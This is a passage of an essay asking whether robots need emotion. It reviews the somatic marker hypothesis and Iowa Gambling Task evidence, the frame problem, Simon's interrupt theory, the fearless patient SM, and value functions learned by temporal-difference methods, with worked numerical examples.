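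| Card | Deck | Outcome | New estimate for that deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +100 | 20 |
| 2 | B | +100 | 20 |
| 3 | C | +50 | 10 |
| 4 | D | +50 | 10 |
| 5 | A | +100 | 36 |
| 6 | A | −50 | 18.8 |
| 7 to 14 | B | +100 each time | 86.6 |
| 15 | B | −1,150 | −160.7 |
| 16 | A | +100 | 35.0 |
| 17 | A | −200 | −12.0 |
| 18 | C | +50 | 18 |

The big loss comes on card 15, when the program collects $100 and pays $1,250, so its estimate for deck B becomes 86.6 + 0.2 × (−1,150 − 86.6), or −160.7. Two cards later, its estimate for deck A is negative too. If each penalty in deck C is $50, a card from C breaks even at worst, so the estimate for C can never fall below zero and the program never goes back to A or B. The program is down $100 after 17 cards and should win an average of about $25 a card from then on.

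The program has no body, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. So nobody can argue that a robot would fail this game for lack of emotion.

People may not play the game in the same way. The human brain may use emotion to do its version of this sum, and a person who loses the emotion may be unable to do it. The program also has advantages that Elliot lacked when he was deciding whether to trust a business partner. Somebody has set money as its goal, divided its options into four, and given it every result as a number.

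A defender of somatic markers could call the four estimates markers, because the program learns them from past outcomes and they tag each deck as good or bad. That description is reasonable, but it takes the body out of the theory and leaves something that ranks options, which is all the weak reading requires. The estimates do not shift the program's attention or change what it remembers, so they are not emotions in the functional sense.

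The learning rate affects how readily the program returns to a bad deck. Suppose it sometimes tried a deck at random, as learning programs often do, and drew another $100 from B after the large loss. At a rate of 0.2, its estimate for B would rise only to −108.6, and it would still favor the other decks. At a rate of 1, the estimate would jump to +100, because it would reflect only the latest card, and the program would go straight back to B. This looks somewhat like Elliot's play. Bechara and colleagues report that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. They also cite a mathematical model by Stout, which suggested that the patients' most recent outcome guided their choices more than their whole experience did. A learning rate set too high could produce that pattern in a machine without feelings.

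### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more about the decks than they had told the Iowa researchers, because people asked what is going on in a game may leave out anything they are unsure of. They asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. These students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said how often it gave a penalty and how large the penalties were. They also said which deck they would choose if they had to keep to one for the rest of the game.

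Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and decks A and B are ahead early in the game, so a player who favours them at that stage is responding sensibly to the evidence.

From the first set of questions onward, most students could identify one of those decks, and they identified good decks more reliably than they chose them. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. One of the few exceptions was a student who seemed to have given up and was choosing at random. The 20 students who heard the original questions reproduced the Iowa group's statistically significant results, so the students were probably not unusual. The preference for good decks in the pre-hunch period, the basis of the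 1997 study's title, had never been statistically significant.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said that the hypothesis was about emotional signals, conscious or not, and did not depend on how much players knew. In their view, the students had shown once again that people can know the right choice and fail to make it. They also reasonably asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat, if sweating merely reflects knowledge.

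Maia and McClelland (2005) thought the students' behaviour had a simpler explanation. A player who is not certain which deck is best has a reason to keep trying the others. They had already suggested that the patients' injury might disconnect knowledge from both choices and sweating, in which case the lack of sweating need not cause the bad choices. When they reanalysed their results using the Iowa group's definition of a good deck, at least 80 per cent of the students knew by card 50 that C and D were the good ones. There was no statistically significant evidence that players in the 1997 study sweated more before bad choices any earlier than that.

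This exchange has weakened the claim that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge. But, as Maia and McClelland accept, the questionnaire cannot show that conscious knowledge guided the students' choices, because their answers and choices might both have drawn on the same memories. It also provides no direct evidence about the patients, since Maia and McClelland did not test any.

Sweating is also awkward evidence because it indicates arousal, not valence, so a sweaty palm could mean dread or excitement. The results from decks A and B vary much more than those from C and D, and players might sweat because they expect a big swing in either direction. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game by Tomb and colleagues (2002) in which the good decks had the bigger swings. Players sweated more before choosing the good decks, and chose them more often. The Iowa group replied that the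 sweating might reflect a positive marker in that version and a negative one in the original. That is possible, but then something else must determine whether the player approaches or avoids a deck, and the group had not found a bodily signal that does so.

### The order of the cards

The fixed order of the cards may also explain why the patients play badly. According to Maia and McClelland, deck B pays out about nine times in a row before its first $1,250 penalty. A player therefore learns that B is excellent and then has to unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning.

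Fellows and Farah (2005) separated the two problems by rearranging the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. They left everything else the same, including the long-run results. People with vmPFC damage now did about as well as healthy people.

This result counts against both the theory and the idea that the patients were blind to the future. Decks A and B still paid more per card and lost money in the long run, and the patients presumably still lacked somatic markers, so if the theory were right they should have kept losing. Maia and McClelland point out that the original game does not delay its punishments, because each penalty comes with the card that caused it. A player who cared only about the next card would still do best to choose C or D. The game may therefore measure foresight less than how well people revise what they have learned.

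Trouble with reversals might even explain the patients who knew but did not act on what they knew. In an experiment by Rolls and colleagues (1994), patterns appeared one at a time on a touch screen, and people earned points by touching one pattern and leaving the other alone. Then the researchers swapped the patterns' roles. Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed, but they kept responding in the old way. The patients who had the most trouble with reversals also tended to have the most trouble in daily life. Fellows and Farah found the same pattern in patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC.

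Bechara and colleagues answered that reversal learning itself needs a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that Elliot and many similar patients do very well on the Wisconsin card sorting test, which also requires people to abandon an old rule.

Maia and McClelland were not persuaded, because the card sorting test requires people to switch from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, and this depends on a different part of the prefrontal cortex. They also argued that a stop signal would not have to pass through the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive those connections also impairs reversal learning. A signal that travelled to the heart and sweat glands and back would be slower and noisier.

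The theory can fit the results from the rearranged decks if the Iowa group counts any signal that stops a failing habit as emotional. But we would then learn much less from it about what a robot needs, because the learning rule produces such a signal whenever an estimate falls.

People with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further out in the frontal lobes, can also fail the Iowa game. The Iowa group agrees, and attributes this to poor working memory. A bad score therefore does not by itself show that someone's emotions are impaired.

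### People who get less feedback from the body

The most direct way to test the bodily part of the theory is to study people whose brains receive weaker signals from the body but are otherwise intact. Heims and colleagues (2004) found that people with pure autonomic failure, a rare disease of the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, did no worse than healthy people at the Iowa game, even though they cannot produce normal bodily reactions. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which block much of the feedback from the body below, also played normally.

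Supporters of the theory reply that a spinal injury leaves some routes between body and brain open, including the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Hormones still travel in the blood, and the face still sends signals. They add that pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age or later, so these patients have had decades to develop Damasio's "as if" loop, in which the brain imitates a bodily reaction without waiting for the real one.

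These are fair points, but appealing to the loop means accepting that adults can decide well without the bodily reaction. The theory could still be right that people need a working body while they are learning. Testing that would require studying people who have lacked bodily feedback since birth.

In a 2006 review of the evidence, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence called the theory elegant but thought it needed more support to remain tenable. They argued that players can work out the payoffs consciously, that the sweating can be interpreted in several ways, and that there was too little evidence that feedback from the body causes good choices. According to Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, supporters acknowledge that the theory is most vulnerable on this last question of whether bodily states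 affect decisions at all.

### Where the hypothesis stands now

In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies of sweating in 1,364 healthy people. Across 15 studies, people who sweated more before choosing tended to play better. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in sweating account for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance. Across eight studies, people sweated slightly more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. The correlation was 0.10, so the type of deck accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in sweating. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. The studies also differed in method, and few researchers said they had followed the standard procedures.

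Later results are mixed. In 2021, *Influence Factors for Decision-Making Performance of Suicide Attempters and Suicide Ideators* found that all its groups, including healthy students, sweated more before choosing from bad decks. In 2023, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reported two studies of how people react after an outcome. In one, people sweated more after losses, as the theory predicts, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far into the game each player was. In the other, people sweated more after gains.

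Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues argue that most researchers have made the wrong comparison. In the theory, a signal before a particular choice affects that choice, but researchers usually average each person's sweating over 100 cards and then compare people. Someone who sweats more on average may simply be paying more attention to the game. The team reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 people, comparing each response with that person's own average. When a player's response was one standard deviation above their average, the odds that they were about to choose a bad deck were 14 per cent higher. The effect seemed to come mainly from the first 30 cards, although its change over the game was not statistically significant.

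They regard this finding as consistent with the theory, since the sweating may be an early sign of risk that players learn to heed later. The finding also exposes a problem that dates from the 1990s. Researchers count sweating as coming before a bad choice only when the player goes on to make that choice, so if the sweating was a warning, it failed. When a warning works, the player draws from a good deck, and the researchers count the sweating as a response to that deck. Early in the game, when A and B look like the best decks, the sweating might just as easily be excitement.

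The theory remains influential. Its defenders now tend to make the modest claim that emotional signals, alongside conscious reasoning, help people learn and act on what they learn. This is plausible, and the experiments don't rule it out. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, describes the hypothesis in roughly this way, but it still places emotion before explicit knowledge, the part of the theory that Maia and McClelland did most to undermine. The evidence that sweating or a pounding heart steers people away from bad decks is weak, and it gives engineers no reason to build either into a robot.

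### When less emotion makes more money

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), a team that included Bechara and Damasio, designed a game in which blunted emotions might be an advantage. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. They got $2.50 if they won the toss and lost the dollar if they didn't.

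A bet is worth $1.25 on average and keeping the dollar is worth $1, so it makes sense to bet every time. A player who did so would finish with $25 on average, and would have only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than the original $20. All the players knew the odds.

The researchers compared 19 healthy people, 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, and seven patients with damage elsewhere. The emotion areas included the region damaged in Elliot, the amygdala, and parts of the cortex that sense the body. Healthy players bet in about 58 per cent of rounds and the emotion-area patients in about 84 per cent. The emotion-area patients finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy players with $22.80. The extra bets should have been worth only about $1.30, so about half of that gap was luck with the coin, and the number of bets is better evidence than the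 winnings.

The groups differed most after a lost bet. Healthy players bet in about 40 per cent of the rounds that followed a loss, while patients with damage to emotion areas of the brain bet in about 85 per cent. The seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain behaved like the healthy players, so brain damage in general does not explain the difference.

In both games, people with damaged emotion circuits tend to go back to a gamble soon after losing on it. This is a mistake in the Iowa game, where a large loss from deck B is evidence that the deck is bad, but correct in the coin game, where the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next. Healthy people tend to back away after a loss, which helps when past losses predict future ones but loses money when they don't.

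A program without emotions can make the same kind of mistake in the coin game as the healthy players, so the difference between the two games is not simply that emotion helps in one and reason in the other. If the learning program described earlier starts with the correct estimate that a bet is worth 25 cents more than keeping the dollar, one lost toss lowers the estimate to zero and a second lowers it to −20 cents. The program then stops betting and never corrects the estimate, because it updates only after a bet. It makes this mistake because it revises its estimate after tosses that give no new information about the odds. A program that calculated the value of each bet from the stated odds would bet every time, but it could not do this in the Iowa game, where nobody states the odds.

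The coin game does not settle why the patients act as they do. They may have bet again because the loss did not upset them, or because they are slow to drop a response that was rewarded before, as the reversal account suggests. The reversal account works less well for patients with damage to the amygdala or the body-sensing areas.

Backing away from a loss is also a better policy in life than in the coin game. The players knew the odds, which were fixed and generous, and could lose at most the $20 the researchers had given them. Real investors rarely know the odds, and they can lose everything they have, as Elliot did.

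## Emotions as limits on search and as interruptions

The Iowa game has four decks and the coin game has two choices, so a player can easily consider every option. Few decisions outside a laboratory have so few options. Suppose a robot cooking dinner has ten options at each of eight steps, which makes 10 to the power of 8, or 100 million, possible plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need 100 seconds to check them all. It would need eleven and a half days for twelve steps and about three million years for twenty. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

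An eight-step problem with ten options at each step has 100 million possible plans. If something ruled out all but three options at each step, only 6,561 plans would remain. Several philosophers think emotion narrows people's options in this way. Other writers say emotion makes people drop what they are doing when something urgent happens. A reasoner with unlimited speed and attention would need neither kind of help, because it could examine every plan while watching for trouble.

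### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, tells a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it.

The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers yell at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

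This is the frame problem, a name that originally referred to a narrower problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a program that reasons in formal logic could represent everything an action leaves unchanged. Painting a chair does not move it, but logic alone cannot establish that, and a list of everything that painting a chair does not do would be impractically long. Ransom writes in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* that programmers now have adequate methods for this in narrow domains. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the wider problem as the difficulty of explaining, without appealing to magic, how a system can respond to whatever is relevant in its present context.

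Dennett's last robot fails because it has to examine each irrelevant fact before ignoring it. People rarely do this. Someone making a sandwich at midnight does not have to rule out the possibility that mayonnaise dissolves knives, because it never occurs to them.

### Emotion as a filter

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions stop most irrelevant ideas from coming up. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, quotes his claim that emotions save us from paralysis "by controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning", meaning how much those features stand out. For example, a walker frightened by a bull in a field thinks about how to reach the gate rather than about an unpaid gas bill.

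De Sousa compares this with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even when you know they are equal. De Sousa thinks emotion temporarily keeps most of what a person knows from affecting their reasoning in the same way.

Dylan Evans (2002) developed this into what he called the search hypothesis of emotion. A person making a rational decision has to stop considering consequences at some point, and Evans argued that emotions, not further reasoning, determine when. He presented this as an account of what emotions typically do, not a definition of them. He also thought that arguing over the term "frame problem" was a distraction.

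Ransom reports that Dennett thought de Sousa's idea promising but regretted that nobody had a concrete scheme for building it. If fear makes the gate stand out, an engineer still needs to know how fear picks out the gate. Majeed's partial answer is that emotions have valence, so people notice things that seem good or bad and neglect the rest. Majeed thinks this can happen without shutting out knowledge. In Dennett's story, Majeed thinks, shutting out knowledge would be a mistake, because the robot needs to remember the escape routes and how hard bombs are to defuse. Ignoring what you know saves time, which helps when a car is coming towards you, but it can also keep you frightened of something you know is harmless.

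Ransom has a more serious objection. She accepts that once you know what situation you are in, emotions plausibly help you pick out the relevant facts and options. But first you have to recognise the situation. A lack of milk at home matters when you are in a supermarket, and stops mattering if an earthquake starts while you are there. Ransom argues that emotions cannot identify the situation, because what you feel about a thing depends on the situation. A knife is handy in the kitchen and frightening in an alley. She borrows another example from Darwin, who observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting although neither soup nor beards are. Some other process must therefore do the hard part, recognising the context, before the right emotion can arise.

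This seems mostly right. A defender could point out that a rabbit runs from a hawk whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that few things frighten people so consistently. But a loud bang, a sudden drop and the smell of burning come close, and in those cases stopping at once is useful. Emotion therefore looks more useful as an interruption than as a general guide to relevance.

Some proposals for finding what is relevant do not rely on emotion. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses one by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. They suggest that many specialised processes run in parallel, each responding only to its own kind of information, and compete to put their results in a shared workspace that all of them can read. No central process then has to go through the irrelevant facts one at a time. De Sousa could say that emotion still has to decide which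 process wins, but a learned numerical score might do this just as well.

### Simon's interrupt

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, worked out the case for interruption twenty years before de Sousa's book. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked emotions and did not serve several motives at once, as human thinking does. Simon's argument runs as follows:

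1. The mind is roughly a serial processor, meaning that it can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. It has many goals. It can put them in a queue, give each a regular share of time, or look for one action that serves several. A gentleman's dinner has to satisfy his hunger, but he also wants it cooked, legally obtained and eaten in a dinner jacket.
3. It needs rules for when to stop pursuing a goal. It may stop because it has succeeded, because the result is good enough, because time has run out, or because everything it tried has failed. Simon calls the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement".
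4. So far, none of this requires emotion, as Simon says outright.
5. But some needs cannot wait in a queue. The mind must therefore keep checking for trouble in the background, and be able to set aside its current task when it finds some.

Simon identifies this interruption mechanism with emotion. He lists three triggers: outside events, such as a loud noise; bodily needs; and thoughts or memories that arouse anxiety. Hunger and thirst become more pressing with each hour of deprivation until they cross a threshold and interrupt. The need with the smaller reserve, usually thirst, becomes pressing faster.

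The theory explains a good deal about emotion. A learner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist can do both calmly. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict what they will do. People arouse more emotion than furniture because they are much less predictable. The theory also explains panic, since an alarm that keeps going off interrupts the response to it.

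Interruption does not work well as a definition of emotion, though. Simon admits that it probably does not cover being moved by music. It also includes too much, because by his own account some programs already had simple interrupts. EPAM, a simulation of rote learning, would stop studying one nonsense syllable when the next one appeared, which hardly counts as an emotion.

### By-product or component?

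Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, start from similar requirements. They argue that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when a threat to one motive disturbs the thinking that serves another. Sloman summarised the argument in a 1990 post to an online discussion group, saying that an intelligent agent with limited resources and changing motives in an unpredictable world needs certain mechanisms, which can incidentally produce emotional states.

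A student revising for an exam while she waits for news of her mother's operation may resolve to concentrate but keep thinking about the operation. On Sloman's account, this requires only an important motive, limited attention and a mechanism that lets urgent matters through. She needs no separate module for worry, just as cars and roads can produce a traffic jam without any part designed to cause one.

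Despite its title, *Why robots will have emotions* does not argue that robots need them. *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, 2002) quotes Sloman's later statement that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions". He added that this does not mean intelligence requires emotions. Car engines similarly produce noise, but cars don't need the noise to move. Sloman also thought that feeling an emotion would take extra machinery for self-monitoring, and that nausea would take a body or a simulation of one, but that a nearly disembodied machine could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

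Alvarado and her colleagues at IBM wanted emotion to be a designed component. They thought designers could never foresee every conflict between a machine's processes, so the machine would need a mechanism that reached all its processes to coordinate them in unfamiliar situations. They also noted that good moods help people learn and solve problems, which accounts of emotion based on alarms and conflicts do not explain well. They warned against departing from biology because the only complete intelligent systems then working were living organisms.

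The warning has less force now than it had in 2002. The point about good moods counts against Simon's account of human emotion but has little bearing on what a machine needs. Their argument about coordination is the relevant one. They anticipate the objection that a coordinating mechanism need not be called emotion, and answer that a new name does not change what the mechanism does. That answer is correct if the mechanism does everything the functional definition of emotion requires.

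Pessoa (2017) goes further in *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, arguing that designers should merge emotion with every part of the machine. In the extracts on MindBlog, he says that emotion is interlocked with perception and planning in the brain, so he rejects even the idea that it is a bias applied to them. A robot built his way would perceive the danger as part of seeing the top of a staircase, rather than identifying the staircase first and then consulting a fear module.

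*Getting Emotional*, a post on Conscious Entities, is sceptical about Pessoa's examples. In one, a car breaks down in the desert, and Pessoa suggests that a sense of urgency would make a person look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. The post replies that a calm reasoner can still understand that the situation is urgent, and that panic might prevent any repair. This is a good reply, since a planner that knows how much water is left can work out that the proper repair will take too long. The planner does need a prompt to check the water, but Simon's background monitoring would be enough to provide it.

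Pessoa also describes emotion as a set of mechanisms for valuing things, which help to take costs and benefits into account. A satnav that assigns a cost to every road does that throughout its calculations. If integration requires only this, his argument supports the weak reading. If it requires more, the structure of the human brain doesn't by itself show that a robot needs such integration.

### A woman without fear

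People who lack one of Simon's interrupts are extremely rare. The best known is an American woman called SM in research papers. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic condition, destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. Justin Feinstein and colleagues, including Damasio, tried to frighten her in a study published as *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

SM had told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She repeatedly asked to touch the bigger and more dangerous snakes, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She said she was curious. In a haunted house she led the way, laughed at the monsters, and scared one of the actors by poking him in the head.

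Outside the laboratory, a man on a park bench called her over one night, pulled her down and held a knife to her throat. She calmly told him that he would have to go through her God's angels first, and he let her go. She walked home, and went back to the park the next day. Someone has also threatened her with a gun, and a violent partner nearly killed her. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, so her brain damage cannot explain all of this, but she does not seem to avoid danger as other people do.

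SM's intelligence, memory and language are broadly normal, and she can feel happy, sad or angry, though she has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces. She has brought up three sons. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs offered gambles to SM and another woman with similar damage. Healthy people tend to turn down an even chance of winning or losing unless the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The two women did not show this reluctance. They still responded normally to changes in how much a gamble was worth and how risky it was, so they could rank the options.

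In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues finally frightened SM. She and a pair of twins with the same disease took a deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which is safe in a single breath but makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, but only three of twelve healthy people did. SM gasped, waved at the mask and called for help. Before the test, though, the patients had shown fewer bodily signs of anticipation than the healthy people.

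So the amygdala is not the only source of fear. SM seems to have lost the interrupt that external dangers normally trigger, and perhaps the one that anxious expectation triggers, but kept the one for suffocation. Fear is not wholly separate from the rest of her mind, but an injury could remove most of it and leave much else intact, which fits Alvarado's idea of a component better than Pessoa's idea of thorough integration. Her case does not refute Sloman, who distinguished old, fast reactions such as fright from worry like the student's, which he attributed to conflicts between motives.

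SM's case is also the best support in this area for the middle reading, because knowing that something is dangerous does not reliably make her keep away from it. But, as with Elliot, an injured brain is poor evidence about a designed one. An engineer could make a robot retreat from any danger it recognised without making it afraid.

### What computers use instead

Computers had ways to limit search and interrupt themselves long before anyone tried to give them emotions.

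The simplest way to limit search in a two-player game is to stop examining a move once a strong reply refutes it. In a game with ten moves at each of eight turns, a program that examines the best moves first can reduce the number of final positions it checks from 100 million to 19,999 without changing the result. Programs can also learn which moves are worth examining. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned this, and how to estimate who was winning, by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for the conventional program Stockfish, and still won their match.

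Hardware interrupts closely match Simon's description. When data arrives at a computer's network card, the card signals the processor, which saves its place, deals with the data and goes back to what it was doing. A more urgent signal can interrupt the handling of a less urgent one. Priority queues put the most urgent job first, as a hospital treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle.

A time limit can stop a search as Simon's "impatience" does, but without the mood. A chess program with five seconds left may search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move it has found when the time is up. A timer would have made Dennett's last robot stop deliberating and act, though the robot might still have brought out the bomb. It would also have saved Damasio's patient most of the half-hour he spent with his appointment book.

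None of these devices is an emotion on the middle reading. AlphaZero appraises moves and uses those appraisals to direct its search, but they do not also reorganise its memory and other goals, partly because it has no other goals. An interrupt changes what the processor does next, a queue only ranks jobs, and a timer appraises nothing. Together these devices limit search and handle emergencies, so neither function by itself requires emotion.

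The hard case is a robot that has to do all this at once in an unpredictable place. If a household robot smells smoke while vacuuming, it should stop, turn its cameras towards the kitchen, ignore the doorbell, plan two steps ahead instead of eight, and remember to check the hob next time. If its designers connect all these changes to one danger signal, they have given it a functional emotion. They may well do so, because one signal is simpler than dozens of special rules. But a capable planner might work out the same changes from its knowledge of fires, if it had enough time. The middle reading is therefore more plausible for robots in the open world than for game programs, but this example only supports the claim that such a signal would be convenient, not that it is necessary.

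AlphaZero also did not have to work out what situation it was in, because its designers specified which game it was playing. Ransom blamed this kind of problem for the failure to build generally intelligent machines. Language models have since made much progress on it, and can usually tell from a few lines of text whether a knife belongs to a cook or a mugger. But emotion-like states copied from human writing may be helping them do this.

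### Disgust without a stomach

Moss uses Kismet, an expressive robot head from MIT, to explain why he doubts that engineers could simply give a robot emotions. Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks gave Kismet a version of disgust, which they understood as the rejection of an unwanted stimulus. Human disgust evolved to keep poison out of the body. It comes with nausea and gagging, and one bad oyster can put a person off oysters for life. Parents build on it when they teach children to be clean. Kismet has no digestive system, so Moss thinks it has disgust in name only. A robot made to clean up after a dog would need to be attracted to the mess, not repelled by it.

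Moss makes a similar point about social emotions, most of which he traces to courtship, status and raising children. Evolution shaped these emotions to help people reproduce, sometimes to the individual's harm, and a robot has no such history. A robot minding a child might tell her to stop running because she could fall. Her mother also wants her to be safe, but understands that running is fun and good for her. Moss argues that a robot without biological emotions would have to reason its way through a crowded playground, or work out whether food dropped on the floor is fit to eat, and that the possibilities would overwhelm it.

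Moss is probably right that a robot's disgust would differ greatly from ours, which is a problem for anyone who accepts the strong reading and wants to build such a robot. But he does not show that the robot would be overwhelmed. It needs a filter, and the filter need not have evolved in an animal. AlphaZero learned its filter by playing games against itself, and language models can already give sensible advice about dropped toast and running children.

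Moss also predicted that robots would not pass any meaningful Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Moss could fairly say that five minutes is too short to be meaningful, and that the model had learned about human concerns from people who get hungry and have children. But if the model did learn this way, a machine can acquire much of what people learn to notice through their emotions without having the biology that produced those emotions.

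## Whether a machine's value signal can do the work of emotion

When AlphaZero plays chess, it looks some way ahead and then relies on a learned estimate of who is winning, instead of searching to the end of the game. That estimate is called a value function, and some AI researchers think human emotions do a similar job. If they are right, engineers can already build much of what makes emotion useful without giving a machine a body or moods.

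### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever made this case in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He began with a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man was articulate and did fine on tests and small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might show how much we rely on our built-in emotions to function as agents.

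Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever broadly agreed, though he thought machine learning had no great analogy, because value functions were not then prominent in AI training. The usual method was to let a model take thousands of steps towards an answer, grade the answer, and adjust every step using that one grade, so the model learned nothing until it had finished. A value function gives earlier feedback, much as a chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If the value function rated an approach to a proof as hopeless after a thousand steps, the model could immediately become less likely to try it again.

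Sutskever proposes that emotions adjust the human value function in ways that evolution hard-coded. He thinks this helps explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. The learner already senses how badly the driving is going, so nobody has to score each turn of the wheel.

Patel pointed out that emotions seem very useful for something so simple. Sutskever replied that complicated mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones stay useful across a wider range of situations. We inherited most of our emotions from earlier mammals, with some later adjustment, and they still work in a world those animals never encountered. They also mislead us. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide for people surrounded by food.

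Later in the interview he conceded that people can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, "just more slowly". Taken at face value, this means his argument does not show that a machine needs a value function, let alone an emotion. But without one, a machine could be too slow to do a task in practice. The cooking robot would need three million years to check every twenty-step plan for making dinner.

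Critics have questioned nearly every step of the argument, including whether the man lost all his emotions and whether the damage spared the rest of his thinking. If he was Elliot or someone like him, he kept some emotions and the damage also impaired other thinking. Critics also doubt that emotions are simple, since most people would struggle to explain how shame differs from guilt, or envy from jealousy. Sutskever could answer that a simple mechanism can have complicated results, but then he would be guessing about the brain, because we can't observe that simplicity in our emotional lives.

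A more damaging objection is that emotions carry more information than a single number. Guilt signals that you have wronged somebody and should put it right, while fear signals that you should get away. A value function might score both situations at −8. That score would show that something is wrong, but the machine would need another way to work out what to do about it.

Patel also said the developers of DeepSeek's R1 model had found that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished line of reasoning is, because there are so many possible lines. A programmer, for example, often starts with a wrong idea and recovers. Sutskever said this objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he fully expected value functions to be useful.

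### How an early state comes to look bad

Temporal-difference learning is a standard way for a machine to learn a value function. After each step, the machine compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect:

prediction error = reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the present state

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The machine then moves its estimate for the present state part of the way towards the corrected figure.

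Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always goes from a doorway to a rug, and then to the tassels on the rug's far edge, where it jams. The vacuum loses 10 points when it jams, which ends the run, and nothing else changes its score. The values of all three states start at zero, the discount is 0.9, and the vacuum adds half of each prediction error to the value of the state it is leaving.

| After run | Value of the doorway | Value of the rug | Value of the tassels |
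|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −2.53 | −6.19 | −9.38 |
| Many | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

On the first run, only the value of the tassels falls. On the second, the vacuum moves from the rug to the tassels, now worth −5, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0, or −4.5. The value of the rug falls to −2.25, even though the vacuum has never lost a point there. On the third run, the value of the doorway falls below zero too. If the vacuum could now choose between this doorway and another worth zero, it would choose the other one, two steps before it could lose any points.

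If a charger worth 10 points replaced the tassels, the table would have the same numbers with the signs reversed, and the doorway would come to look good.

This is a kind of foresight that the learner gets from arithmetic. It looks a lot like Damasio's somatic marker, but without the bodily signal.

### Fear, hope and disappointment

Broekens (2018) argues in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference errors. The fully trained vacuum shows how emotions match these errors.

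| Emotion | Nearest quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Negative prediction error | The very first jam gives an error of −10 |
| Joy | Positive prediction error | An unexpected charger gives an error of +10 |
| Fear | Low value, or a negative error in an imagined future | The doorway to the tassels is worth −8.1 |
| Hope | High value, or a positive error in an imagined future | A doorway to the charger is worth 8.1 |
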